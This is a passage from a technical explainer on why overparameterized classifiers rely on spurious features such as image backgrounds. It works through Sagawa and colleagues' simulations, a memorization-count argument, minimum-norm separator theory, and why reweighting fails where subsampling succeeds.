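
$$p_{\mathrm{maj}}=\frac{n_{\mathrm{maj}}}{n}$$

At 1 there would be no exceptions, and at 0.5, with groups of equal size, the background would be uncorrelated with the type of bird.

The spurious-core information ratio compares the noise in the two features:

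$$r_{s:c}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}}}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}}}$$

The ratio's numerator is the variance of the core feature among examples with the same label. In a photograph of a duck, an odd pose or a branch across the bill would increase this variance. The denominator is the corresponding variance for the spurious feature, which fog over a lake or reeds hiding the water would increase. A ratio above 1 means roughly that the water is easier to see than the duck.

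The ratio concerns whether a model can tell that the background is water, and the majority fraction concerns how reliably water indicates the type of bird. A cue is useful only if the model can detect it and it predicts the label. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) gives the example of a network that sees only shades of grey and so can't use the colour of digits, even if colour agrees with the label almost every time.

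### The artificial dataset

Each example in the simulations has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both either 1 or −1. The input is a list of 200 numbers, 100 for the core feature and 100 for the spurious feature:

$$x_{\mathrm{core}}\mid y\sim\mathcal N(y\mathbf 1,\ \sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}}I)\qquad x_{\mathrm{spu}}\mid a\sim\mathcal N(a\mathbf 1,\ \sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}}I)$$

Every core number is the label plus independent random noise, and every spurious number is the attribute plus noise. In the standard setting, Sagawa and colleagues used 3,000 training points with a majority fraction of 0.9, which gives 2,700 majority points and 300 minority points. They set the core variance to 100 and the spurious variance to 1, which gives an information ratio of 100.

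A single core number has the same sign as the label only 54% of the time, because the noise is ten times as large as the signal. Averaging all 100 core numbers cuts the variance from 100 to 1, and the sign of the average matches the label 84% of the time. A single spurious number matches the sign of the spurious attribute 84% of the time, and the average of 100 almost always does. The best classifier that uses only the core feature therefore has an error of about 16% in every group, and no classifier can have a lower worst-group error on this data.

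As in the Waterbirds experiment, the model was logistic regression on m random features, trained with the reweighted objective. Here it took the 200 numbers directly as input, without a pretrained network.

### What the simulations showed

The results followed the same pattern as those on photographs. The lowest worst-group test error, 28.5%, came from a model too small to fit every training point. As the models grew well beyond the size needed for zero training error, worst-group error levelled off at around 55%, while average error was lower than in the small models.

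Sagawa and colleagues compared error across groups for a model with 80 random features and one with 10,000. The small model had low error in all groups, on both training data and new data. The large model fitted every training point and did very well on new majority points, but had high error on new minority points.

Here, minority and majority points with the same label have core features from the same distribution, so whatever a model learns about the core feature from the 2,700 majority points applies equally to the minority. The minority's small size therefore can't explain why it is so much harder, and only reliance on the spurious feature could. In Waterbirds, by contrast, some of the error on the rarest group could come from its having only 56 training images.

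A control experiment confirmed this. Sagawa and colleagues replaced the spurious numbers with noise centred on zero, which carried no information about the attribute. Increasing model size no longer did harm, and the lowest worst-group error now came from an overparameterized model, so fitting all 3,000 noisy points was not harmful in itself.

A plateau of 55% also shows that the large models used a mixture of the core and spurious features. A classifier that used only the spurious feature would get nearly every new minority point wrong, and one that used only the core feature would get about 16% wrong.

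### Varying one property at a time

Sagawa and colleagues tried majority fractions of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, keeping the information ratio at 100. Increasing model size hurt worst-group error more at higher majority fractions. When the groups were balanced, at a fraction of 0.5, the overparameterized models had lower worst-group error than all of the small ones.

They also tested information ratios of 0.1, 1 and 100 at a majority fraction of 0.9, changing only the spurious variance, which does not affect the best achievable worst-group error. Small models beat large ones on worst-group error only at ratios of 1 and 100. They tested no ratio between 0.1 and 1, so the turning point could be anywhere in that range. Larger models had lower average error in every setting.

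Increasing model size hurt performance on the worst group only when both properties were high enough. The two properties affected small models differently. Raising the information ratio made almost no difference to small models, because the spurious attribute agrees with the label exactly half the time in the reweighted data. A small model gains nothing from the spurious feature, however little noise that feature contains. Reweighting has little effect on a large model, so the model can exploit a feature that is right for 90% of the points.

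Raising the majority fraction increased worst-group error in both small and large models. The small models probably got worse because they had too few minority points to learn from. At a fraction of 0.99, only 30 of the 3,000 points are in the minority, and reweighting makes them account for half of the training loss. A model with 80 adjustable coefficients is small relative to the whole dataset, but it has more coefficients than there are minority points, so it can easily fit those points using their chance details.

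*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) proves a result about early training under similar conditions. When a two-layer network is trained on data with small minority groups, its output soon depends almost entirely on the spurious feature if that feature has a much lower noise-to-signal ratio than the core feature.

Fazla and Hashemi's formulas for early margins also show that a stronger spurious feature can make up for a smaller majority fraction. For the network to learn the spurious feature first, that feature must be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature at a majority fraction of 0.9, and more than 2.5 times as strong at 0.7. At 0.5, no strength is enough. Both proofs are about which feature a network learns faster, not how much it has to memorize.

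### Counting the points to memorize

In their slides, Sagawa and colleagues explain these results by counting the points that a model has to memorize under each strategy. A model that uses the spurious feature has to memorize the two minority groups, while one that uses the core feature has to memorize the outliers in all four groups, which are the points whose core feature is misleading. Most of these outliers are in the majority groups because those groups are so large.

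In the standard setting, relying on the spurious feature requires less memorization. It leaves 300 of the 3,000 points to memorize, while relying on the core feature leaves about 16%, or 476.

A mixture of the two strategies can leave fewer points to memorize than either one alone. The table below gives the expected number for each strategy, assuming a linear classifier that averages the 100 numbers for each feature. The mixture weights the two averages to leave the fewest points, and the last column gives the mixture's error on new minority points.

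| p_maj | r_s:c | Core only | Spurious only | Best mixture | Minority error of mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 476 | 300 | 212 | 54% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 476 | 30 | 29 | 91% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 476 | 1,500 | 476 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 476 | 681 | 339 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 476 | 1,202 | 454 | 18% |

In the simulations, large models already did worse than small ones at an information ratio of 1. Comparing pure strategies fails to predict this, because the spurious feature alone would leave more points to memorize than the core feature alone. The best mixture explains it, because it puts enough weight on the spurious feature to misclassify 36% of new minority points. At a ratio of 0.1, the best mixture gives the spurious feature very little weight and misclassifies 18% of them, which is below the 28.5% of the best small model in the standard setting.

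The 54% in the first row is also close to the plateau of 55%, but this may be partly luck. The count leaves out the damage that memorized noise does to predictions on new points, and it treats all points as equally hard to memorize. The theorem in the 2020 paper replaces the count with the size of the weights that a linear model needs.

### Measuring the two properties in real data

The majority fraction is easy to calculate when group labels are available, but it can be misleading. In CelebA, the majority groups would be men who are not blond and blond women, who together make up only 55% of the training set. The simulations suggest that increasing model size should do little harm when the groups are this close to balanced, yet it did a great deal of harm on CelebA. The majority fraction doesn't show the imbalance that matters here, which is that very few of the men are blond. The simulations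 couldn't reveal this problem because they used equal shares of both labels and equal shares of both attributes.

The information ratio is harder to measure in photographs, because nobody can say which pixel values belong to the bird and how much of their variation is noise. Sagawa and colleagues mention two further complications that their artificial data avoids. Real groups can differ in more than the label and the attribute. For example, one group may have more wrong labels. Recognizing a bird may also take a more complicated function of the image than recognizing water, which could matter even if both signals were equally noisy.

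Label errors can also change how many points a model has to memorize. In Waterbirds, about 68 of the landbirds mislabelled as waterbirds probably have water backgrounds. A model that classifies by the background fits these images without memorizing them, while one that classifies by the bird has to memorize them or learn their species as exceptions. Label errors of this kind therefore act like extra noise in the core feature.

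*Freeze then Train* (Ye, Zou and Zhang, 2022) assigns noise levels to both features in real datasets. For Waterbirds, it gives 0% for the core feature, which overlooks the mislabelled species, and 5% for the spurious feature. The 5% is the share of images in which the background disagrees with the label (1 minus the majority fraction), so it doesn't measure how clearly the image shows the water. By this measure the bird is the less noisy feature, but this doesn't contradict premise 4 of the 2020 argument, because that premise is about a different kind of noise.

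Experiments by Ye and colleagues show that core noise matters in real images. They flipped some of the labels in Waterbirds to raise the core noise and kept the spurious noise fixed at 5%. They then trained a ResNet-50 with ERM, refitted its last layer on data with balanced backgrounds, and compared the result with the same network before ERM training. ERM training improved worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points when no labels were flipped, but lowered it by 5.5 points at 10% core noise. ERM training began to lower accuracy at 6% core noise, just above the level of spurious noise.

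Ye and colleagues' theory puts the turning point where core and spurious noise are equal, which fits Waterbirds well but CelebA less well. For CelebA, they first removed some of the non-blond women to lower the spurious noise from 42% to 6%, and ERM training still helped slightly when the core noise was 10%. They did not vary network size on either dataset.

*Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) estimates how much information about the label comes only from the spurious feature. It uses Waterbirds and Dominoes, a dataset where each image combines a photograph of a car or truck with a digit. Worst-group accuracy tended to be lower when the spurious feature provided more of this unique information. The measure depends on both how often the spurious feature agrees with the label and how clearly it appears, so it cannot separate the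 majority fraction from the information ratio.

Bell and colleagues come closest to covering everything in the count. They argue that a dataset's difficulty depends on how often label and attribute occur together, how easily a model can predict the attribute, and how easily it can predict the label. They combine these in one statistic:

$$K=\log\frac{P(\text{worst-group test labels}\mid\text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{worst-group test labels}\mid\text{ERM model})}$$

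K is high if a reweighted model explains the worst group much better than an ERM model does. With a ResNet-50, K is 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but only 0.22 for a set of animal and plant photos taken in Asia or Europe, where the continent is the spurious attribute. A linear classifier on pretrained features identified the continent no better than chance, so the continent is a fair real-world example of a very noisy spurious feature. MultiNLI has a K of −0.15, but this was measured with BERT and isn't comparable with the other values.

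Bell and colleagues checked K by altering the photographs, and it changed in the same direction as in the simulations. K rose when they strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds or CelebA. In Waterbirds it also rose when they added noise to the birds, and it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds, provided that background and label were correlated.

These are good signs that the same properties matter in a deep network trained on images. But K measures how much reweighting helps, so it would be a poor guide in the case the 2020 argument is about, where both networks fit every training example. Reweighting might then make little difference, and K could be close to zero even though both networks relied heavily on the background. Bell and colleagues partly avoid this problem by choosing models by worst-group accuracy on held-out data, which can favour networks that have not fitted every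 example.

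## Why the minimum-norm solution favours the spurious feature

The number of memorized points accounts for most of the simulation results. But logistic regression adjusts its weights to lower a loss, so this number matters only if memorizing a point affects the weights that training arrives at. Sagawa and colleagues proved such a connection in a simplified linear model, where training leads to the smallest weights that fit the data and every memorized point makes the weights larger.

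### A linear model with noise features

As in the simulations, each example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, but its input now has three parts:

$$x_{\mathrm{core}}\mid y\sim\mathcal N(y,\sigma^2_{\mathrm{core}})\qquad x_{\mathrm{spu}}\mid a\sim\mathcal N(a,\sigma^2_{\mathrm{spu}})\qquad x_{\mathrm{noise}}\sim\mathcal N\!\Big(0,\frac{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}{N}I_N\Big)$$

The core and spurious features are each a single number that stands in for the average of 100 numbers in the simulations, so a variance of 1 here corresponds to a variance of 100 for each of those numbers. The N noise features are new and are unrelated to the label or the attribute. They correspond to the chance details of a photograph, such as the exact position of a twig.

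The classifier adds up the three parts, each with its own weights, and predicts the sign of the total:

$$f(x)=w_{\mathrm{core}}x_{\mathrm{core}}+w_{\mathrm{spu}}x_{\mathrm{spu}}+w_{\mathrm{noise}}\cdot x_{\mathrm{noise}}$$

The number of noise features, N, measures the size of the model. With N = 0, the model has only two weights and cannot memorize anything. This is an odd measure of size because increasing N adds information to the input, whereas enlarging an image network leaves the photographs unchanged.

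Sagawa and colleagues checked whether the difference matters by comparing this model with the random-feature models from their simulations. The worst-group errors matched when both were overparameterized. They differed at small sizes, where a few random features capture very little of the input, while the linear model can always use the core feature.

### Why one noise vector can fit one point

The noise features of each example form a vector, and the vectors of different examples are nearly orthogonal, meaning at right angles. The overlap between two vectors is the sum of the N products of their matching entries. For two different examples, each product is as likely to be negative as positive, so most of the sum cancels out and its typical size is σ²_noise/√N. For a vector multiplied by itself, every product is a square, so nothing cancels and the sum is close to σ²_noise. With σ²_noise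 = 1 and a million noise features, a vector's overlap with itself is about 1 and its overlap with any other is typically about 0.001.

Suppose the model misclassifies one training photograph of a duck on a lawn. Adding that photograph's noise vector to w_noise can correct the error, because it raises the model's output on the photograph by 1 and changes its output on any other by only about a thousandth. The correction doesn't help the model classify a new photograph of a duck on a lawn, which has its own independent noise vector. Memorization here means only this kind of correction.

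### From logistic regression to the smallest weights

When N is much larger than the number of training points n, infinitely many weight vectors classify every training point correctly. The logistic loss on a point is log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which keeps falling as the margin y f(x) grows. Doubling the weights of a classifier that gets every training point right doubles all its margins and lowers the loss, so no finite weights minimize it. The predicted class depends only on the direction of the weights, so we need to know which direction training leads to.

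Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, answered this for training with a penalty on large weights, in the limit where the penalty shrinks to zero. The classifier then approaches the max-margin classifier, which among all weight vectors of length 1 has the largest smallest margin:

$$\hat w^{\mathrm{mm}}=\arg\max_{\|w\|=1}\ \min_i\ y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)$$

As the penalty shrinks, the weights grow without limit, and eventually only the smallest margin matters. Take two perfect classifiers with weight vectors of length 1, one with a smallest margin of 0.10 and the other with 0.09, and multiply both weight vectors by a large number t. A point with margin m then has a loss of about exp(−tm). On 3,000 points, the first classifier has a total loss of at most about 3,000·exp(−0.10t), while the second has a loss of about exp(−0.09t) from its worst point alone. Once t passes about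 800, the first classifier has the lower loss, even if the second has larger margins on the other 2,999 points. Multiplying some points' losses by fixed constants changes how large t must be but not the limiting classifier, so ERM and reweighting lead to the same one.

Gradient descent reaches the same classifier without any penalty. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that after t steps the weights are

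$$w(t)=\hat w\,\log t+\rho(t)$$

where ŵ points in the max-margin direction and ρ(t) grows so much more slowly than log t that it stops affecting the direction. Each step adds up the training points, giving a point with margin m a weight of about exp(−m). As the margins grow, the points with the smallest ones come to dominate the sum.

Convergence to the max-margin direction is very slow, however. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from that direction generally falls only in proportion to 1/log t. Halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The limit also depends on the algorithm. In a small example, Soudry and colleagues found that Adam, a popular variant that adapts the step size for each weight, fitted every point but did not approach the max-margin classifier.

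The max-margin classifier can also be described by the size of its weights. If a classifier of length 1 has a smallest margin of 0.1, then multiplying its weights by 10 raises that margin to 1 and gives the weights a length of 10. The larger the original margin, the shorter the weights after this rescaling. The max-margin classifier is therefore a rescaled version of the minimum-norm separator:

$$\hat w^{\mathrm{minnorm}}=\arg\min_w\ \|w\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } i$$

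A separator here is any weight vector that gives every training point a margin of at least 1.

### Memorization as a coefficient

Sagawa and colleagues write the noise weights as a sum of the training points' own noise vectors, each with a coefficient:

$$w_{\mathrm{noise}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\alpha_i\,x^{(i)}_{\mathrm{noise}}$$

The minimum-norm separator always has this form. Any part of w_noise at right angles to all the training vectors would make the weights longer without changing the output on a single training point. A model memorizes point i if its coefficient is large:

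$$|\alpha_i|\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma^2}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}$$

Here γ is a constant, and the proof uses γ² = 0.9. A noise vector's overlap with itself is about σ²_noise, so point i's own noise vector contributes about α_i σ²_noise to the model's output on that point. The model has therefore memorized a point if the point's own noise vector contributes at least nine-tenths of the required margin of 1.

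In this model, this definition nearly coincides with Feldman's leave-one-out score. Suppose the core and spurious features together give a point a margin of −0.3, so the noise vector must supply 1.3 to reach a margin of 1. Leaving the point out of training would hardly change the two feature weights, so the model would misclassify it and its leave-one-out score is 1. The score is also 1 for any other point where the noise vector supplies more than 1. The threshold of 0.9 adds only the points that the features barely classify correctly. The definition also leaves out useful memorization, such as learning a rare pose from a single photograph, because the noise vectors don't help with other examples.

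Memorization makes the weights longer. If the two features leave a point short of the required margin by an amount d, its coefficient has to be about d/σ²_noise in size. Because the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal, their squared lengths simply add up:

$$\|w\|^2\approx w_{\mathrm{core}}^2+w_{\mathrm{spu}}^2+\frac{1}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}d_i^2\qquad d_i=\max\big(0,\ 1-y_i(w_{\mathrm{core}}x^{(i)}_{\mathrm{core}}+w_{\mathrm{spu}}x^{(i)}_{\mathrm{spu}})\big)$$

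The feature weights add only a few units to the squared norm however many training points there are, while the contributions from the shortfalls add up over the whole training set. With enough data, the minimum-norm separator is therefore close to the one with the smallest total squared shortfall. Minimizing that total can differ from memorizing the fewest points, because a shortfall of 2 adds as much to the total as four shortfalls of 1.

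### What each feature costs

Sagawa and colleagues first compare separators that use only one of the two features. Their Proposition 1 says that when the spurious feature has little noise and N is large enough, there is very probably a separator with no weight on the core feature and

$$\|w^{\text{use-spu}}\|^2\ \le\ \gamma_1^2+\frac{\gamma_2\,n_{\min}}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}$$

where γ₁ and γ₂ are constants and n_min is the number of minority points. The proof constructs this separator. A spurious weight of about 1.31 gives every majority point a margin above 1, so none of them needs any memorization. The same weight pushes every minority point the wrong way by up to about 1.58, and the proof gives each minority noise vector a contribution of 2.61 to make up for it. Adding another million majority points would not increase the cost.

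Proposition 2 concerns separators with no weight on the spurious feature. Under the theorem's noise conditions, and with at least 100 minority points, all of them very probably satisfy

$$\|w^{\text{use-core}}\|^2\ \ge\ \frac{\gamma_3\,n}{\sigma^2_{\mathrm{noise}}}$$

The core feature has the wrong sign in a fixed share of all points, about 16% when its noise variance is 1. Raising the core weight makes the margins on those points worse, while lowering it leaves the other points short of the required margin. A model that relies on the core feature must therefore memorize a fixed share of the whole training set, and doubling the number of majority points roughly doubles the squared norm needed to do so. If the majority is large enough compared with the minority, the solution that uses the spurious feature has the smaller norm.

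### A worked example with 3,000 points

The propositions don't specify how large the majority has to be. The example below uses the 2020 paper's model but is not from the paper, and its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic. The core noise variance is 1, the spurious feature has no noise, and the noise vectors have squared length 1 and are exactly orthogonal. A share q of the 3,000 training points is in the minority. The squared norms below are expected values and leave out the feature weights' own contribution, which is at most about 1.

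With only the spurious feature, a weight of w gives majority points a margin of w and minority points a margin of −w. The cost is

$$n\big[(1-q)(1-w)^2+q(1+w)^2\big]$$

This is lowest at w = 1 − 2q, where it equals 4q(1 − q)n. For q = 0.1, the weight is 0.8. The 2,700 majority points each fall short by 0.2 and together contribute 108, while the 300 minority points each fall short by 1.8 and together contribute 972, for a total of 1,080.

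With only the core feature, the best weight is about 0.67 and the objective value is about 0.46n, or 1,390, whatever the minority share q. Using only the spurious feature gives a lower value when q is below about 0.13 and a higher one above that. Simply counting the points with misleading features would put this threshold at about 0.16.

A separator can also use both features, which gives a much lower objective value. At q = 0.1, the best weights are about 0.56 for the core feature and 0.68 for the spurious one, and the objective falls to about 670. The spurious feature raises the margins of majority points whose core value is weak or misleading, and the core feature reduces the shortfall of most minority points.

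The model's average output on new minority points is 0.56 − 0.68 = −0.12, which is on the wrong side of zero, and it misclassifies about 58% of them. With the core feature alone, it would misclassify 16%. A model using only these two features would misclassify about 210 training points, about as few as the best mixture in the earlier count. In this example, the solution with the smallest weights does involve little memorization.

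The same calculation at other minority shares gives:

| Minority share | Cost, spurious only | Cost, core only | Cost, both | Minority test error, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 120 | 1,390 | 110 | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 570 | 1,390 | 410 | 79% |
| 10% | 1,080 | 1,390 | 670 | 58% |
| 20% | 1,920 | 1,390 | 1,020 | 39% |
| 50% | 3,000 | 1,390 | 1,390 | 16% |

The model keeps some weight on the spurious feature after the minority share passes 13%, rather than switching entirely to the core feature. At 20%, a separator that uses only the core feature has a smaller norm than one that uses only the spurious feature, but the minimum-norm separator still uses both, and its minority error is more than twice what it could be. The spurious weight reaches zero only when the groups are balanced.

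These figures assume a very large N. A new point's noise vector overlaps slightly with all the memorized ones, which disturbs the output by about √(670/N). With a million noise features, the disturbance is typically 0.026 and hardly matters. With 10,000 features, it is 0.26, almost half the core weight, and would cause extra errors in every group.

### Low average error with a high minority error

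At q = 0.1, the mixture misclassifies only 1.4% of new majority points, so its average error is about 7%, compared with 16% for the core feature alone. No classifier could have a noticeably lower average error, because the spurious attribute agrees with the label 90% of the time and the best possible rule uses this correlation. Bombari and Mondelli prove a related trade-off for regression, in which relying on a spurious feature can lower test loss as long as the correlation holds.

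*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the max-margin result to explain why trained classifiers work on new data, since standard bounds guarantee a low test error when the margins are large. Those bounds apply to the average error, so they allow a very high error in a small group.

The rule with the lowest possible average error misclassifies about 54% of minority points in this example. A small model trained with ERM would come close to that rule, because the rule needs only the two feature weights. The minority error under ERM is therefore about as high with N = 0 as with a huge N. This fits the simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, in which ERM models had worst-group errors above 48% at every size.

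### Theorem 1

The main theorem covers all separators, including those that use both features. It has one part for very large models and one for the smallest possible model.

For large models, it has five conditions. The table also shows what each one means for the smallest dataset that the theorem allows.

| Condition | At the smallest allowed size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| n_min ≥ 100 | 100 minority points | Keeps proportions in the sample close to their expected values |
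| p_maj ≥ 1 − 1/2001 | 200,000 majority points | Makes memorizing the minority cheap by comparison |
| σ²_core ≥ 1 | The core feature misleads on at least 16% of points | Makes relying on the core feature expensive |
| σ²_spu ≤ 1/(16 log(100 n_maj)) | At most 0.0037 | Makes the spurious feature reliable within each group |
| σ²_noise ≤ n_maj/600² | At most 0.56 | Keeps memorization from being so cheap that the features hardly matter |

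Under these conditions there is some number N₀ such that, for every N above N₀ and with high probability over the draw of the training data,

$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(\hat w^{\mathrm{mm}})\ \ge\ \tfrac{2}{3}$$

An error of two-thirds is worse than flipping a coin.

The second part sets N = 0, p_maj = 1 − 1/2001, σ²_core = 1 and σ²_spu = 0, and lets the number of points in both the majority and the minority grow without limit. Training with the reweighted loss then gives

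$$\mathrm{Err}_{\mathrm{wg}}(\hat w^{\mathrm{rw}})\ <\ \tfrac{1}{4}$$

As in the simulations, the spurious feature does not help a small model after reweighting. With unlimited data, the best weights are 2/σ²_core for the core feature and zero for the spurious one, which gives an error of about 16% in every group. The bound of a quarter is higher to allow for estimation error.

That allowance matters when the minority is tiny. Sagawa and colleagues bound the variance of the estimated weights by a constant times 1/(p_maj(1 − p_maj)). This factor is 4 for balanced groups and about 2,000 at the theorem's majority fraction, so the bound is about 500 times higher for the same amount of data. Small reweighted models can therefore also do badly when there are few minority points, as they did in the simulations.

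### How the proof reaches two-thirds

The proof begins with the separator from Proposition 1, whose squared norm is about 1.7 + 6.8 n_min/σ²_noise. The minimum-norm separator's squared norm can't be larger. Each majority point it memorizes adds at least 0.81/σ²_noise to that squared norm, where 0.81 is the square of the threshold 0.9, so it can memorize at most about 8.4 majority points for every minority point. With 2,000 majority points to each minority point, that is about 0.4% of the majority, which the proof rounds up to 0.5%.

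The combined output of the two features must therefore have the correct sign on at least 99.5% of majority points. Let S be the standard deviation of this output within a group. To keep errors that rare, the average output on majority points with a positive label, which is w_core + w_spu, must be at least about 2.5S.

For minority points with a positive label, the spurious feature has the opposite sign and the average output is w_core − w_spu. That equals 2w_core minus the majority average, so it is at most 2w_core − 2.5S. The core feature's own noise contributes to S, so w_core is at most S when the core noise variance is at least 1. The average output on these minority points is therefore at most −0.5S, and by this calculation at least 69% of them fall on the wrong side of zero. Small allowances for the remaining overlap between noise vectors and for chance in the sample lower the bound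 in the proof to two-thirds.

The theorem is best read as proof that the effect can occur, in a case extreme enough to make the proof manageable. Its ratio of 2,000 to 1 is not a threshold at which large models begin to fail. The same steps would give a minority error above one-half at a ratio of roughly 400 to 1. In the worked example, which did not need rough bounds, the minority error passed one-half at a minority share between 10% and 20%, which is fewer than ten majority points for each minority point.

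### How far the theorem is from the experiments

Neither of the image datasets in the 2020 experiments meets the theorem's conditions. Even CelebA, the larger of the two, has fewer training images than the 200,100 that the theorem requires. Waterbirds has about 19 majority images for each of its 240 minority images, whereas the theorem requires 2,000 for each, or 480,000 in total. The theorem also requires the core feature's noise variance to be at least 269 times the spurious feature's, while a ratio of 100 was enough in the simulations.

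The required model size is even further from practice. The theorem gives no value for N₀, but the proof assumes that the overlap between any two noise vectors is at most σ²_noise/n⁶. Since the typical overlap is σ²_noise/√N, N would have to be at least about n¹², which is a 64-digit number for 200,100 points. Sagawa and colleagues probably chose such a strict limit to simplify the proof, since the linear model behaved like the simulated random-feature models at sizes they could train. The theorem doesn't cover sizes between N = 0 and N₀, so it doesn't show that error rises steadily with size, or that the problem starts where the model first fits every training point.

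The max-margin part of the argument carries over better to the Waterbirds experiment, where the model was a logistic regression on fixed random features. Sagawa and colleagues trained it with a penalty of only 10⁻⁹, which they included for numerical stability. Rosset and colleagues' theorem describes what happens to a model of this kind as the penalty approaches zero, once the model can fit every image. How much norm the model needs to memorize a photograph remains unproved, because random features are not neatly divided into core, spurious and noise.

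For the CelebA networks, the theory is more of an analogy. Training changed every layer and lasted only 50 epochs, and convergence to the maximum margin is slow even in a linear model. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10 for much longer, and it kept changing long after it had fitted almost every image. Training error was already down to 0.6% at epoch 200, but between then and epoch 4,000 the norm of the last layer grew from 19.6 to 27.5 and validation error fell from 11.1% to 8.9%.

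The proof by Soudry and colleagues extends to a deep network only if training changes a single layer and, from some point on, each unit stays on or off for each training example. When all the layers change, many solutions can have the same maximum margin, and they expect gradient descent to have further biases that select among these solutions. Those biases could favour the spurious feature or the core feature, regardless of which has the smaller memorization cost.

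## Why reweighting fails where removing majority data works

Subsampling, like reweighting, is meant to make every group count equally, but it does so by randomly discarding images until every group is as small as the smallest. Sagawa and colleagues found that, in large models, increasing model size raised worst-group error with reweighting but lowered it with subsampling. An example with a linear classifier and three images shows why.

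### What a weight of 100 does

The classifier has one weight for the core feature and one for the spurious feature, and there are no noise features. Each image's features are multiplied by its label, so the classifier is correct when their weighted sum is positive. After this multiplication, the first training image, a majority image with a half-hidden bird, has a core value of 0.5 and a spurious value of 1. The second, a minority image with a clear bird, has a core value of 2 and a spurious value of −1.

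The minimum-norm separator has a core weight of 0.8 and a spurious weight of 0.6, which gives both images a margin of exactly 1. Training therefore tends towards a spurious weight 0.75 times the core weight.

Once margins are large, the logistic loss on a point with margin m is close to e^(−m). Multiplying the loss on the minority image by 100 then has about the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from its margin, because 100·e^(−m) ≈ e^(−(m − 4.6)). A shift of 4.6 is big when margins are around 1, but it stays fixed while margins grow without limit.

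The two images are at right angles, so with the simplified loss e^(−m), very small steps and weights that start at zero, the margins after training time t have an exact form:

$$m_{\text{minority}}=\log(1+500\,t)\qquad m_{\text{majority}}=\log(1+1.25\,t)$$

Without the factor of 100, the 500 would be 5. The table gives the spurious weight divided by the core weight.

| Training time | Equal weights | Minority loss × 100 |
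|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | −0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 10¹² | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Limit | 0.75 | 0.75 |

A new minority image with a half-hidden bird (core 0.5, spurious −1) is classified correctly only if this ratio is below 0.5. At time 1,000, the reweighted classifier gets it right and the ordinary one gets it wrong. By time 1,000,000, both get it wrong. Reweighting changes the classifier during training but not the one it eventually converges to, though convergence takes a very long time.

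Training on 100 copies of the minority image would have the same effect as the weight. Using 100 different minority images instead could change the limit, because each would need its own margin.

### Earlier experiments with neural networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018) had already looked for this fading in neural networks in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, prompted by Soudry and colleagues' max-margin theorem. They trained a convolutional network on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, multiplied the loss on one class by factors as small as 1/256, and tracked the share of test photographs the network labelled "dog". The weights shifted that share a good deal early in training, but after 1,000 epochs the share had no clear relation to the weights.

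The same result held with 5% of the training labels flipped, and with BERT on the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. With BERT, the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to fade, whereas people usually fine-tune it for three or four.

Networks trained with different weightings also tended to agree on individual images. On average, a test photograph got the same label under 82% of the 17 weightings, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random start. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the label for each weighting was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some of the randomness.

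An L2 penalty, which discourages large network weights, restored part of the effect of reweighting. This fits the two-image example, where a shift of 4.6 stays important if a penalty stops the margins from growing. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and doesn't penalize large network weights, restored none of the effect. Networks with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, also kept some of it, but Byrd and Lipton could not establish why. They found it awkward that the strength of the penalty, which has nothing to do with class proportions, should determine how much the importance weights matter.

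Removing part of one class, by contrast, clearly moved the network's predictions towards the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not move them back. These experiments weighted whole classes and had no planted spurious feature, so they are evidence about loss weighting in general, not about minority groups.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of why the effect of the weights fades, based on the fact that gradient descent tends towards large margins. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), their results for finite training show that the benefit of the weights depends on how the weights affect the margin and how well they balance the training data against the target data.

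### What changes when majority images go

Suppose the training set gains a third image, from the majority, that shows a clear bird and has a core value of 2 and a spurious value of 1. The weights of 0.8 and 0.6 already give this image a margin of 2.2, so adding it doesn't change the minimum-norm separator.

Subsampling would keep the minority image and one of the two majority images. If it discards the majority image with the half-hidden bird, the two remaining images have the same core value and opposite spurious values. The minimum-norm separator then has a core weight of 0.5 and a spurious weight of zero. Reweighting the loss with positive weights could not produce this separator, because the image of the half-hidden bird would still need a margin of 1 in the limit, however small the weight on its loss.

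If subsampling discards the clear bird instead, nothing changes. But when it keeps only a few dozen of the thousands of majority images, it discards most of the awkward ones.

In the earlier example with 3,000 points and a 10% minority, subsampling discards 2,400 of the 2,700 majority points, including about 380 whose core feature indicates the wrong label. The memorization cost falls from 1,390 to about 280 for a separator that uses only the core feature, and from 1,080 to 600 for one that uses only the spurious feature. The minimum-norm separator no longer uses the spurious feature, and its error on new minority points falls from 58% to 16%.

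Discarding data without regard to group would not help in this way. It would reduce the memorization each feature requires by the same proportion, so the model would still rely on the same feature. Randomly cutting Waterbirds to 5% of its size would also leave only about three waterbirds on land.

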